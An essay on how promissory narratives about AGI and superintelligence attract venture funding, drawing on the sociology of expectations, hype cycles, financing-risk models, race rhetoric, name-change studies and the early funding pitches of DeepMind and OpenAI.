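# How promissory narratives shape investment in risky advanced AI projects

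## What promissory narratives are and how they are studied

A promissory narrative is an account of a future benefit, told to win money, support or permission in the present. In April 2026 Ineffable Intelligence, a five-month-old London laboratory, raised $1.1 billion with no product, no revenue and no published plan for what it would build. It did have a well-known founder, David Silver, formerly of Google DeepMind, and a mission "to make first contact with superintelligence", according to *Ineffable Intelligence Announces $1.1 Billion Seed Financing* (2026), a notice from the company's lawyers, Cooley.

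Ineffable's deal was a seed round, the first substantial sale of shares in a young company. Venture capital firms led it. These firms invest pooled money in many young companies, expecting most to fail and the few successes to cover the losses. A company's valuation is the price that a sale of shares implies for the whole company. Cooley puts Ineffable's at $5.1 billion including the new money, so the investors bought a little over a fifth of a company they valued at $4 billion without it. Before a US company first sells shares to the public, it must file a prospectus (Form S-1) that describes its business, finances and risks. A foreign company such as Ineffable would normally file the equivalent Form F-1. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most or all of the intellectual work people can do, and superintelligence is AI that goes well beyond human ability. Definitions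 of AGI differ, which matters for funding because a company can declare a loose definition met years before a strict one.

Ineffable's backers were candid about how little there was to inspect. Huang and Lin's *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, written for Sequoia Capital, which co-led the funding round, describes a "superlearner" that will discover all knowledge through its own experience, from motor skills to intellectual breakthroughs. *The Superlearner*, by Index Ventures, another investor, presents the deal as "the ultimate people bet", on a founder pursuing something that nobody can yet fully describe. For three decades, a group of sociologists has studied how such accounts affect the present, while nobody yet knows whether they are right about the future.

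### Looking at the future instead of into it

Promissory narratives are a subject of the sociology of expectations, a branch of science and technology studies (STS) that examines how shared beliefs about a technology's future steer present action. Brown and Michael (2003), in *A Sociology of Expectations*, describe this approach as a shift from looking into the future to looking at it. They treat a forecast or a "breakthrough" as something people do now to gather resources, coordinate work and manage uncertainty. Borup, Brown and colleagues (2006), in the journal editorial *The sociology of expectations in science and technology*, define technological expectations as representations, made in the present, of future technological situations and capabilities.

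The sociologists Brown and Michael studied xenotransplantation, the use of animal organs and tissues in human patients. In the early 1990s, gene transfer seemed to offer a way to overcome the immune system's rejection of pig organs, and one leading British company expected to be running clinical trials in 1996. Some years after 1996, Brown and Michael interviewed researchers, surgeons, regulators and patients' representatives, and ran focus groups with the public. Nearly everyone now found the old optimism naive. A regulator explained that the official committee had a transplant surgeon but no neurologist because everybody had been thinking of whole organs, not of animal cells for treating the brain. The committee's membership still reflected the earlier promise, even though people had lost faith in it.

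The interviewees disagreed about stem cells, the next promised technology. A kidney surgeon expected no comparable obstacles because growing human cells, unlike putting a pig's kidney into a person, was not "unnatural". A biotechnology researcher at the institute known for cloning expected the "same brick walls", and added that people who need money are under pressure to hype. Brown and Michael explain the disagreement using the sociologist Donald MacKenzie's idea of the certainty trough. People who run the experiments know how much can go wrong, and outsiders with rival methods or moral objections have their own doubts. Those in between, who use the knowledge without producing it, tend to be the most certain. A scientist who founds a company can occupy two of these positions on the same day, being cautious while running experiments and certain while talking to a funder.

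That explanation rests on a small set of interviews in one field, but AI specialists have described something similar. Galanos (2023), in *Expectations and Expertise in Artificial Intelligence*, interviewed 25 specialists based in the UK, mostly before the current boom. They complained that hype could harm their research, because people would expect or fear more than researchers could deliver. Many also admitted that they often had to exaggerate slightly to convince investors and secure funds.

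Brown and Michael make a further point that does not depend on who is certain of what. A rise in share value rewards the entrepreneur at once, while investors, patients and public bodies usually carry the cost if the promise fails years later. By then the entrepreneurs may have moved on to another speculative field. The authors see few constraints on exaggeration in such a system. (Disappointment was not the last word on xenotransplantation itself: surgeons put a gene-edited pig heart into a living patient in 2022 and a pig kidney into another in 2024, more than a quarter of a century after the company's date.)

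### From promise to requirement

Promise-makers can easily exaggerate, yet they sometimes feel bound by what they have said. Van Lente (1993), in *Promising technology*, gives the field's standard explanation, which is that people convert promises into requirements. This sequence is now known as the promise-requirement cycle.

1. Someone makes a general promise, such as a television picture as sharp as cinema film.
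2. Firms, funders or ministries accept it and put it on their agendas. It is no longer one option among many: the promise-maker now has to deliver, and rivals have to explain why they are standing aside.
3. Those who accepted the promise translate it into specifications, budgets and milestones. These open a protected space, meaning a project whose members can work for a time without showing a profit.
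4. Results come in and the parties compare them with the milestones.
5. The promise-maker strengthens, qualifies or withdraws the promise, and the revised version starts another round.

High-definition television was one of Van Lente's own cases. In 1986 Japan sought international approval for its analogue system as the world standard. European governments and manufacturers blocked the proposal and launched a rival programme the same year, because it was too risky to ignore a future that others were preparing for. In the early 1990s American engineers overtook both with a digital design. The requirement to compete thus moved public money on several continents, although most of the early entrants had backed the wrong technology.

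*Our Seed Round* (Dean, 2026) shows the first steps of a cycle. It announced $1.2 billion for Discovery Loop, a company founded that August to build AI for important problems in machine learning, science and engineering. That promise is very general, but Dean also reports more than 5,000 automated improvement loops and productivity per person at least ten times what the team had seen elsewhere. Figures like these could become milestones. For now, the company chooses the measures, and Dean supports the tenfold claim only by referring to "various metrics".

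Funding can continue after a shortfall at the fourth step. Backers often tolerate a gap between promise and performance, especially if the promise-maker can offer new evidence or a persuasive explanation for the delay. The fourth step may also never come, because some promises are so broad and concern a future so distant that nobody can check them now. The researcher Andreu Belsunces calls this condition deep hype.

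While a cycle is running, expectations serve three functions, which Harro van Lente set out in a 2012 article that Pollock and Williams build on in *After Hype* (2026). Expectations give legitimacy by justifying spending on an unproven technology and sheltering it from some of the usual challenges. They give direction by suggesting which of many possible technical paths is worth taking. They also allow coordination, because people who share a picture of the future can work out their own parts in it without a central plan. Ineffable's funding round shows all three on a small scale. The British government's Sovereign AI Fund took part, which is a form of public approval. Prospective staff could tell what kind of research they would be doing from the plan to learn from experience, with no pre-training on human text. Nvidia, which sells the chips that such research uses, was among the investors.

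### Those who promise and those who choose

STS scholars distinguish promise-makers, who advance a promise, from selectors, such as investors, grantmakers and industry analysts, who decide whether to back it. Joly and Le Renard (2021) call promise-makers "promise entrepreneurs" and argue that a promise needs both legitimacy and credibility to convince its audiences. A promise-maker usually earns legitimacy by tying the technology to a problem that people already want solved. Credibility depends heavily on the promise-maker's track record and supporters. A "people bet" is a decision to back a promise almost entirely because of its credibility.

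Some firms make a living from expectations by working between the two parties. Pollock and Williams (2010), in *The business of expectations*, call them promissory organisations and ask why some kinds of promissory behaviour have more influence than others. Their later book opens with Juvo, a 2014 start-up that wanted to give people without bank accounts a financial identity based on how they topped up their mobile phones. Juvo projected that this could unlock $250 billion of world output, but industry analysts did not know how to categorise the company. It then hired specialists in dealing with analysts, who helped it present the same business as the first member of a new category, "Financial Identity as a Service". The analysts adopted the category, the press followed, and firms as large as Mastercard began to help build the market. Pollock and Williams call this "tamed" hype, as opposed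 to the wild kind. This is a single, successful case, and start-ups that tried the same approach and failed leave much less evidence for sociologists to study. Still, it suggests that the selectors' categories can matter as much as the promise-maker's eloquence.

### Promissory science

Studies of genomics and biotechnology examined the role of finance earlier than most. In *Biocapital* (2006), Kaushik Sunder Rajan, an anthropologist who did fieldwork among biotechnology firms in the United States and India, argued that such a firm has to sell a vision of its future product to stay in business while it tries to develop one. The vision can sustain the firm even if the product never comes. "Promissory science" is a convenient name for research in which the promise is part of the means of production.

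Mike Fortun's *Promising Genomics* (2008) follows one such company, deCODE Genetics of Reykjavik, which proposed to find the genes behind common diseases by combining Icelanders' medical records, family trees and DNA. In December 1998 the Icelandic parliament passed a law allowing a private licensee to build a national health database, and deCODE obtained the licence. Many Icelanders bought shares on an unofficial market for well over $18, the price at which the company listed on Nasdaq in 2000. Nobody built the database, and deCODE filed for bankruptcy in 2009. Yet its scientists had published a long run of genetic discoveries, and the drug company Amgen bought the business for $415 million in 2012. Fortun argues that an observer in 1999 could not have sorted deCODE's statements into solid science and hype, because so much depended on what investors, legislators and patients did next.

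Audétat (2022), in *Promising Technosciences in the Economy of Attention*, argues more generally that promises are part of research and innovation, not merely an aid to them. Brown (2006), in *Shifting tenses*, describes a related shift in how people judge science, from "regimes of truth" to "regimes of hope". In a regime of truth, people judge a treatment or theory by present evidence, whereas in a regime of hope they value it for what it might become and treat present evidence mainly as a sign of that potential.

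### Expectations that alter their own chances

All this assumes that statements about the future can change it, an idea known as performativity. The term comes from the philosopher J. L. Austin, who noticed that some utterances ("I name this ship…") perform an action rather than describe one. Michel Callon extended the idea to economics in 1998, arguing that economic theories help build the markets they are supposed to describe. According to Nerlich (2017), people who picture the future of a technology in a certain way start to act on that picture, for instance by investing, and so bring that future about.

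MacKenzie's *An Engine, Not a Camera* (2006) distinguishes several things that can happen when people in a market use a theory, and the same distinctions apply to expectations. Using an expectation may change nothing, as when an analyst quotes a revenue forecast in a memo but would have recommended the same purchase without it. Using a theory or expectation may also make it more accurate. When an exchange for share options opened in Chicago in 1973, prices fitted the new Black–Scholes formula badly. Traders then used the formula to find options whose prices differed from its predictions and traded on the difference, and over the following years the fit became close. Use may also make a theory or expectation less accurate. Portfolio insurance, which drew on the same body of theory, required its users to sell when prices fell. In the crash of October 1987, so many of them sold at once that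 they probably helped cause violent price jumps, which the theory assumed would not occur.

Only the second and third cases are performative in the sense used here. Establishing either requires showing that events would have gone differently without the expectation, which the studies above rarely attempt. A laboratory can use money raised on a promise to hire researchers and buy computers, so a promise to assemble a strong laboratory is largely self-fulfilling once investors believe it. But their belief does not determine whether the laboratory's method works. Investors funded years of work on pig organs, for example, but their confidence did not change how the human immune system responds to those organs.

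The economic sociologist Jens Beckert calls such images of the future fictional expectations. They are like fiction in that people act as if the imagined future were going to happen, although under real uncertainty they cannot calculate whether it will. The term does not mean that the expectations are false. Beckert (2021) attributes much of organisations' power to their ability to construct credible images of this sort and to shape the future through them.

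Sheila Jasanoff and Sang-Hyun Kim work on a larger scale. They define a sociotechnical imaginary as a community's shared vision of a desirable future, attainable through science and technology, that its institutions stabilise and its members perform in public. They first compared views of nuclear power, which American officials saw mainly as a danger for the state to contain and South Koreans saw as a route to national development. Imaginaries outlast expectations about a field, which outlast expectations about a single project. This is one reason the failure of one company, or even several, may do little damage to the larger promise they all drew on.

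### The hype cycle, and what hype is not

Outside universities, the best-known picture of technological expectations is a chart called the hype cycle. Gartner, an American firm that sells technology advice to large organisations, introduced it in 1995 to help clients decide when to adopt a new technology. The chart plots expectations against time. The line starts low, at a "trigger" such as a laboratory demonstration, and climbs steeply to a "peak of inflated expectations". It then drops into a "trough of disillusionment", rises more gently along a "slope of enlightenment" and levels out below the peak on a "plateau of productivity". Gartner's analysts place each technology as a dot on the same curve and estimate how many years it will take to reach the plateau.

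Researchers who have tested the chart against the histories of real technologies have found many that do not follow it, though it is appealing as a description of mood. It can also lead to circular reasoning, which Brown and Michael had found among their interviewees. People infer that a technology is young from the high hopes surrounding it, then explain the high hopes by its youth. The curve is convenient for people making promises because it shows disappointment as a stage on the way to success. Galanos objects to AI researchers' seasonal version of the story, in which an "AI winter" follows each boom. AI is a bundle of applications, many of which kept developing through the supposed winters, and when the hype seemed to fade, it tended to move from one social group to another.

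Hype is collective, heightened expectation about a technology that runs ahead of the evidence, though it may prove right. Pollock and Williams want researchers to study it symmetrically, without deciding in advance whether it is true or false, and they object to equating it with lying. Many early claims, they argue, can't be verified for innocent reasons, because there has been no time to collect data, the technology needs years of adjustment in use, or it becomes useful only once a great many people have it. Critics they discuss are less forgiving and speak of "near-lies" and dishonesty. A workable way to distinguish hype from lying is to separate statements about the future from statements about the present. Elizabeth Holmes went to prison for deceiving investors in Theranos, her blood-testing company, about such matters as what its machines could already do. If she had said only that they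 would one day transform medicine, that would have been hype.

Pollock and Williams propose that hype is productive if it lets a promising technology come to fruition, whether or not it was true when uttered. This test may suit a historian, but an investor has to decide before the outcome is known.

A forecast differs from hype in its purpose. A forecaster tries to predict accurately what will happen, ideally with a date and a probability, and others can check how accurate the prediction was. The same sentence about AGI by 2030 may be a forecast in a research report and part of a promissory narrative in a pitch, depending on what the speaker wants the audience to do.

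Lastly, in a bubble, investors push the price of an asset far above any plausible estimate of its worth, many of them hoping to sell to someone more optimistic, until the price collapses. Pollock and Williams hold that every bubble involves hype, but that hype can also persist, taper off or settle into ordinary business as evidence arrives. The dotcom boom ended in a crash, but some historians credit it with funding digital infrastructure that later companies built on.

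## How a promise can bring about the funding it needs

Promises to build AGI are expensive to test. A laboratory can't find out whether its method works until someone pays for the researchers and computers, and few people will pay without a reason to expect success. A promissory narrative gives them that reason before there are any results. If enough investors accept it, the laboratory gets the money it needs to produce results, and good results support a bigger promise and a bigger funding round.

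### The loop and where it breaks

Ineffable Intelligence is about halfway through the cycle from one promise to the next. Investors believed Silver's promise enough to fund it, so the company can now hire researchers and buy computing power. Silver will have to base his next pitch on whatever results the researchers produce.

The loop can break at any of these points. Investors may not believe the promise, or they may believe it but hold back because they doubt anyone will fund the next stage. Money may also buy less than the plan assumed. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2018) described industry research groups competing for a limited pool of talented researchers. When several laboratories raise billions at once, part of the money goes to higher pay for the same people. The researchers may then find that the method doesn't work, as happened for years with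 pig organs. Even good results may fail to impress investors if a rival has better ones.

In some explanations of the loop, results play very little part. Belsunces Gonçalves (2025), in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, argues from the public statements of AGI leaders that uncertainty, imaginative accounts of the technology and venture capital reinforce one another. Nobody knows what AGI would be or when it might arrive, so many such accounts are possible, and they generate more excitement and uncertainty. Vagueness also helps a promise survive disappointment, because promoters of a broadly defined technology can change direction or rebrand. A company that promised insulin has much less room to explain a failure.

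This could explain how a company raises several rounds of funding on promises alone, but it explains less about investment in laboratories that already have paying customers. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) include the ordinary link between results and investment in their account of accelerating AI, in which better AI attracts more investment in AI companies and in research on better chips.

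### A worked example

A hypothetical example shows how a promise can make itself true. Suppose success would be worth $20 billion to investors, and they are willing to spend up to the point where they expect to break even. They would then give a laboratory $20 billion multiplied by the chance of success they believe in. Suppose also that the method needs a computer costing about $3 billion, and that the true chance of success is 5% if the laboratory raises less than that and 40% if it raises more.

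| Chance investors believe in | Capital they supply | True chance if the $3 billion computer matters | True chance if money makes no difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $1 billion | 5% | 5% |
| 10% | $2 billion | 5% | 5% |
| 20% | $4 billion | 40% | 5% |
| 40% | $8 billion | 40% | 5% |
| 80% | $16 billion | 40% | 5% |

If the computer matters, a belief that the laboratory has a 5% chance of success is self-fulfilling. Investors supply $1 billion, the laboratory can't afford the computer, and its chance is 5%. A belief of 40% is also self-fulfilling, because investors then supply enough to buy the computer. Pessimists and optimists could each look at the outcome and conclude that they had judged the technology correctly.

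When investors believe the project has a 15% chance of success, they put in exactly $3 billion, the minimum needed to buy the computer. A founder who talks them up from 5% to 10% has exaggerated to no purpose, because the $2 billion raised is still too little. A founder who talks them up to 20% raises $4 billion, and the true chance of success rises above 20%. But a founder can also promise too much. At a belief of 80%, investors spend $16 billion on a prize worth $8 billion on average.

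Suppose instead that the method is wrong, so the chance stays at 5% whatever anyone spends. The promise of 20% still brings in $4 billion, but the expected return is only $1 billion. On the day of the pitch, the two cases could look identical to investors. If they learn the true chance after the first round, they supply $8 billion in the next round if the computer raised the chance and $1 billion if it didn't. Deep hype delays this correction, since investors who can't check the promise may go on believing in 20%.

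So far the example has left out danger. Suppose the chance of a serious accident rises by half a percentage point with each billion spent, because larger systems can do more harm and hurried laboratories check less. The promise of 20% then raises the accident risk from 0.5% to 2%, while the chance of success goes from 5% to 40%. The investors have still made a good decision, because an extra $3 billion has bought them a 35-percentage-point higher chance of a $20 billion prize, which is worth $7 billion on average. But if an accident would cost everyone else $1 trillion, the additional risk costs the public $15 billion on average. The investors' calculation leaves out this cost, along with any benefits of success to outsiders, which might be large. A promise that comes true can therefore leave the world in more danger than one that nobody believed. If the method is wrong, the public may bear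 the extra risk for nothing, unless a system that fails commercially is also too weak to do harm.

In practice, the chance of success doesn't jump at a single sum, and investors don't follow so neat a rule. But the only special feature the example needs to produce two self-confirming beliefs is a chance of success that rises steeply at some point as capital grows. Whether AGI research has this feature is an empirical question, though laboratories assume in their pitches that it does.

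### Why early investors care about later ones

A young laboratory usually needs several funding rounds, so its first investors have to guess what later investors will believe in a year or two. In *Financing Risk and Innovation*, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf (2017) use the term "financing risk" for the danger that later investors may refuse to fund a firm's next stage even though its own prospects haven't changed. They quote an email that Douglas Leone, a partner at the venture capital firm Sequoia, wrote in October 2008, during the financial crisis. His attitude was to "batten down the hatches", and he thought any company without at least a year's cash was in trouble.

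In their mathematical model, a firm needs a fixed sum to attempt a hurdle, such as proving that its technology works. The attempt may fail, lead to a sale of the firm, or leave the firm needing more money to try again. Investors watch a public signal of whether others will fund start-ups next time. The signal can be good or bad, and it tends to persist.

In the example behind the paper's charts, each attempt costs 100 and has a 20% chance of failure, a 50% chance of a sale and a 30% chance of needing another 100. A buyer pays 300 if funding is plentiful at the time of the sale but only 100 if it has dried up, because the firm then has no alternative. The signal has an 80% chance of staying as it is, and investors want a 10% return. Putting these values into the paper's formula gives a project worth about 23 more than it costs when the signal is good and about 35 less than it costs when the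 signal is bad. Investors therefore rationally fund the firm when the signal is good and let it go bankrupt when the signal is bad, even though its science is the same in both cases.

This result depends on the sale price. If a funding drought meant only that the firm might lose a later opportunity, today's attempt could still be worth its cost. Investors would then fund it, investors in the next period would do the same, and the forecast of a drought would be wrong. The forecast can be self-fulfilling only if it also makes today's attempt less valuable.

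One rich investor cannot solve the problem by promising to pay for the next round as well, because when that round comes, the investor will face the same poor prospects as everyone else and have the same reason to stop. In the model, only a backer able to go on paying indefinitely avoids this problem. At a 10% return, such a backer must have ten times the cost of each period, or $50 million for a firm that needs $5 million per period. A laboratory spending $5 billion a year would need a backer willing to set aside $50 billion, which may be one reason large technology companies are such valuable partners.

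A binding commitment to pay would help, but investors in a novel project want to be able to stop after a disappointing experiment, and a founder who already has the money will probably go on spending it. Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf compare a coal power plant, which investors can safely finance in full at the start, with a refinery for a new biofuel, which needs pilot tests first. The biofuel project has to keep returning to investors for money, and a change in their mood could end its funding. Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf therefore suggest that extremely novel technologies may need "hot" financial markets, in which investors expect other investors to keep paying. Canals, railways, telephones and the internet all spread during such periods.

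The model also allows a more favorable interpretation of the many failures that follow a boom. Investors may fund more experimental projects when money is plentiful, in which case more should fail but the successes should be larger. In an earlier study of venture-backed firms, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf found that those funded in booms were more likely to fail, but the ones that succeeded created more value and produced more patents. *Financing Risk and Bubbles of Innovation*, their 2011 draft and one of the first public versions of the argument, went further and proposed that financial markets drive bubbles of innovation rather than merely responding to new technology.

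A promise of AGI can thus lead an investor who privately doubts it to invest, as long as the investor thinks others will believe it at the next funding round. The model doesn't show that promises have this effect, because it treats changes in the funding climate as external shocks. But a story that many investors know, and expect one another to know, is an obvious candidate for keeping the signal good.

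The giant seed rounds of 2026 do not fit the theory well, because it implies that the most experimental firms should receive small sums in stages so that investors can stop early. Ineffable, for example, received $1.1 billion at the outset. Perhaps even a first experiment in this field costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Or investors may have given up some of their ability to stop early in order to protect the company in case funding became harder to raise.

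### Expectations that coordinate an industry

Beliefs about other people's plans can organise a whole industry as well as a funding round. In 1965 Gordon Moore, then head of research at the chip-maker Fairchild Semiconductor, observed that the number of components on a chip had been doubling every year and predicted that this would continue for a decade. In 1975 he revised the pace to a doubling every two years. No law of physics required either rate, but suppliers could use Moore's law as a shared schedule. A new generation of chips needs new printing machines, materials, design software and customers at about the same time, and suppliers must begin work years ahead. A supplier that planned for slower progress risked arriving late with a product nobody wanted, so each had a reason to keep to the schedule because it expected the others to. From the 1990s the industry wrote its targets into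 shared roadmaps, and Moore himself came to call his law something of a self-fulfilling prophecy.

The same industry also shows the limits of coordination. Chip-makers expected processor speeds to keep climbing too, and Intel thought its Pentium 4 design could eventually reach 10 gigahertz. In the mid-2000s speeds stalled at around 4 gigahertz because the chips grew too hot. The firms were as rich and well organised as before, and the number of components per chip kept rising because there was still room to shrink them.

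Scaling laws may play a similar role in AI. A scaling law describes how a model's performance steadily improves as its makers use more computing power, data and parameters. Jared Kaplan and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, published the best-known early version in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020). They found that a language model's error in predicting text falls along a smooth curve. Each tenfold increase in computing power, if used well, reduces the error by about 11%.

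Such a curve is more useful to someone raising money than a general hope of progress, because it connects a sum to a predicted result. It also gives chip-makers, data-centre builders and power companies a reason to prepare for larger training runs before anyone has ordered them. The curve also creates a continuing need for promises. If each further 11% improvement takes ten times as much computing power, a laboratory that relies on scaling alone soon needs far more capital than its last results brought in, even if chips keep getting cheaper.

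However, Moore's law was a forecast of what an industry would do by a certain date, and the industry could make it true by doing it. A scaling law predicts only what would happen if somebody paid for more computing power. Investors' belief can determine how far along the curve a laboratory gets, but not the curve's shape. The promise is the further claim that lower error will eventually lead to AGI, or to enough revenue to pay for the computers. The curve doesn't show whether that claim is true, though a pitch can easily make it seem to.

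### Talk of a race

Rivals can keep each other's funding loop going. If one laboratory tells investors that it must spend heavily because its competitor will, the competitor can cite the resulting funding round in its own pitch. Suppose that each of two laboratories could raise $1 billion on its own merits, and that each raises another 80 cents for every dollar it expects the other to have. Each would end up with $5 billion, $4 billion of it because of the other laboratory, even though neither had learned anything new about its technology. If each instead raised an extra dollar for every dollar it expected the other to have, the amounts would keep growing without limit.

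Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh distinguished early on between the risks of an actual race to develop AI and those of the race narrative. They warned that laboratories might cut corners on safety and that conflict between states could become more likely. They also acknowledged that the narrative had some basis in fact, since China had announced ambitious goals for global leadership in AI.

The narrative has since spread. In 2024 a US congressional commission on China recommended a programme "dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI, and likened it to the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. Rendall and colleagues cite this recommendation and President Trump's slogan of September 2026, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" But they judge that China does not so far appear bent on racing to superintelligence, and they urge the United States not to provoke a race that all humanity could lose. If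 they are right about China, American talk of a race was premature, but it could become accurate if Chinese leaders respond to it.

According to a passage reproduced in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), the US–China race for dominance is largely a fiction promoted almost entirely in the West, the race to AGI that does exist is mainly between US-based companies, and many of the story's promoters stand to gain investment and looser regulation. In *Against racing to AGI* (2025), Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubted that a race to AGI was under way, though they thought the rhetoric had moved in that direction. One of their examples is OpenAI's argument that restricting the use of copyrighted material would harm America's prospects against China.

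People who make that argument are seeking permission, which can be worth as much to a laboratory as money. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) describes officials and AI firms in both countries using the language of an arms race to hold off regulation. It quotes Senator Ted Cruz, who wanted America to "outrace them in innovation, not saddle AI developers with European-style regulations". Lighter rules would allow faster development, which the other country could cite as proof that it must hurry.

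All this makes a good case that race talk benefits the people who use it, but it is harder to say how much they would have raised without it. Two firms with similar technology and the same potential customers would compete for capital even if neither used the word "race".

### Can words move money without results?

The cleanest evidence comes from companies that changed little except their names. *A Rose.com by Any Other Name* (Cooper, Dimitrov and Rau, 2001) studied 95 firms that took internet-related "dotcom" names in 1998 and 1999. Over the ten days surrounding the announcement, the total return on their shares was about 74 percentage points higher than would otherwise have been expected. The gain was similar whether or not a firm did much business on the internet. The study found no sign that it faded afterwards, though the sample ends before the crash of 2000. A follow-up, *Managerial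 actions in response to a market downturn* (Cooper, Rau and three colleagues, 2005), found that after the crash, investors rewarded firms for removing the dotcom from their names.

However, a new name may reflect a real change in strategy. Lee (2001), in *What's in a name.com?*, compared cosmetic name changes with those that accompanied other strategic moves. Share prices rose significantly after ".com" announcements in general, but the reaction was significantly larger when the firm was also making other strategic moves. Even in a boom, investors apparently gave some weight to what firms were actually doing.

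The economist Owen Lamont suggests another way to test whether investors are responding to news. In *Name changes as a bubble symptom*, he looks at companies that already had a fashionable word in their names for unrelated reasons. Shares in Greenland Technologies, a machinery company in New Jersey, swung in response to political news about Greenland. The news could hardly have changed the company's profits, so investors must have been reacting to its name.

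In April 2026, Allbirds, a struggling shoe company, announced that it would move into AI and call itself NewBird AI. Its shares rose 582% in a day, taking its market value from $22 million to $148 million. Myseum, a company with annual revenue of $550 (not thousands or millions), added ".AI" to its name, and its shares rose 129%. Lamont, writing a week after the Allbirds announcement, counted 33 AI-themed name changes on major US exchanges since 2023. As far as he knew, none of the earlier ones he lists had produced a spectacular jump, so for most of the AI boom, an AI-themed name alone was apparently not enough to cause one.

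These cases also concern share prices, and a company receives nothing when existing shareholders trade with one another at a higher price. It gains if it can then sell new shares or borrow more easily, which Allbirds may have had in mind. Mark Malek of Siebert Financial told Axios that the company was probably hoping to attract some of the money pouring into AI infrastructure (*With Allbirds AI pivot, a familiar strategy takes flight*, 2026). Nearly all of the 95 dotcom firms also traded outside the main exchanges, where small orders can move prices a long way. Venture capitalists, by contrast, can question a laboratory's founder and check references before investing hundreds of millions of dollars.

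A sceptic can therefore accept the name-change studies and still hold that investors fund AGI on the basis of results. The leading laboratories raised their largest sums after releasing models that people could use. Even Ineffable's investors could say that they backed Silver for his results at DeepMind, where he led the team behind AlphaGo, the program that beat one of the world's best Go players in 2016. On this view, the promise only describes the next piece of work.

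Dated records would help to decide between the two accounts. Researchers would need to know when investors agreed terms, which can be months before the public announcement, and what those investors knew then about the laboratory's test results. If capital follows results, funding should rise after unexpectedly good results and barely change when a founder only changes the pitch. If talk has an effect of its own, laboratories with similar results and similarly experienced founders should raise more when they promise AGI than when they promise a narrower product. To test the effect of race talk, researchers could look for cases where one laboratory's funding round led investors to put more into a rival while neither had anything new to show.

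These comparisons would cover only the first half of the loop, from promise to capital. To learn whether the capital then improves the chance of success, researchers would need to compare equally promising laboratories that raised different amounts by luck, for example because some closed a round just before a market fall and others had to raise money just after it. Few laboratories are alike enough for this, and private companies seldom publish the terms they were offered. But if the better-funded laboratories reached more of their technical milestones, that would be evidence that the $3 billion computer matters. If they did no better, the extra money probably made little difference.

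## What AGI companies tell their funders

To find out whether promising AGI raises more money than promising something narrower, researchers would need to know what founders told their investors, but most of those conversations were private. The surviving evidence consists of founders' recollections, emails disclosed in a lawsuit, a leaked slide deck, company announcements and, since October 2026, the prospectus Anthropic filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. The prospectus deserves more trust than founders' recollections or blog posts, which can misremember a meeting or omit an awkward fact, because shareholders can sue a company that misleads them in a prospectus.

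Five elements recur in AGI companies' pitches to funders, though few pitches contain all five. Founders describe an upside with no clear limit. They treat powerful AI as inevitable, regardless of who builds it. They say or imply that the time to invest is short. They present their own laboratory as unusually responsible. They also leave the end point vague, so nobody can say exactly when the company has done what it promised.

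### DeepMind's twenty-year project

In 2010 Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg wanted money for a London company that would build AGI, a goal most AI researchers then avoided mentioning. Cade Metz tells the story in *Genius Makers* (2021). Hassabis and Legg spoke at a futurist conference that the venture capitalist Peter Thiel supported, partly to meet him. Hassabis, who later said he had needed someone crazy enough to fund an AGI company, caught Thiel's interest at a party by talking about chess. He waited until the next day to pitch the company, and Thiel invested.

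DeepMind's plan was to "solve intelligence" and then use it to solve everything else. The second step covers every problem anyone might want solved, so the upside has no limit. The plan doesn't mention a product or a customer. Hassabis has often said that the founders thought of DeepMind as a twenty-year project, which would end around 2030. Belsunces Gonçalves cites Legg's 2011 estimate of a 50% chance of AGI by 2028. Legg also called AI his number one risk for the century.

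The investors made their money before either date. By the end of 2013 DeepMind had a program that learned to play several Atari video games from the pixels on the screen. In January 2014 Google bought the company for between $400 million and $650 million, according to press reports, although DeepMind had nothing to sell. The early backers profited because a much richer company came to believe the same promise, though Google, unlike Thiel, could inspect the Atari program first.

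### OpenAI's changing terms

OpenAI began in December 2015 as a nonprofit, so its first funders were donors. In the founding announcement, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever wrote that it was "hard to fathom" how much human-level AI could benefit society, and equally hard to imagine how much damage it could do in the wrong hands or with the wrong design. They declined to predict when it would arrive, but wrote that when it came within reach, the world would need a leading laboratory that could put "a good outcome for all over its own self-interest". This is an early and clear statement of the responsible-builder claim, and it explains why a donor who feared AI might fund its development.

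OpenAI announced that its funders had committed $1 billion, but that it expected to spend only a tiny fraction of this in the next few years. Emails that OpenAI published in 2024, during its legal dispute with Elon Musk, show that Brockman and Sam Altman had planned to raise $100 million. Musk urged them to announce far more "to avoid sounding hopeless" beside Google and Facebook, and offered to cover whatever other people didn't provide. By OpenAI's account, the nonprofit eventually received a little over $130 million in donations. The $1 billion was therefore also a promise, and it helped the new laboratory look like a serious employer to researchers with offers from Google.

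Donations on that scale couldn't pay for the computers the founders wanted. In March 2019 OpenAI set up a for-profit arm and told the public it would need to invest billions of dollars in the coming years. Its first investors could earn at most 100 times what they put in, and anything above that would go to the nonprofit.

Someone who put $10 million into OpenAI on these terms could receive up to $1 billion. If the only alternative were losing everything, the investment would break even on average at a 1% chance of the full payout. Without the cap, an investor who imagined a return of 10,000 times the stake would break even at 0.01%. Nobody can tell a 0.01% chance of building AGI from no chance at all, so the promise of uncapped returns can make an investment look reasonable at almost any level of doubt. By capping returns at a hundredfold, OpenAI was still telling investors that it thought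 larger ones were possible, and it wrote that if it succeeded, it expected to create orders of magnitude more value than it would owe them.

OpenAI placed a notice in a purple box at the start of its investors' paperwork. In the version it later published, the company warned that it might never make a profit and that its duty to its mission came before any obligation to make one. It advised investors to view their money "in the spirit of a donation", since it was hard to know what role money would play in a world with AGI. Start-ups seldom tell investors so plainly that they may get nothing. But OpenAI's reason is itself an enormous promise, because only a technology that transformed the whole economy could put the role of money in doubt. The notice might therefore attract excited investors as well as deter cautious ones.

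In an interview in May 2019, Altman said that OpenAI had no idea how it would earn revenue, but had made investors a "soft promise" that once it had built a generally intelligent system, it would ask the system how to generate a return. When the audience laughed, he said he actually believed this would happen. Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI two months later.

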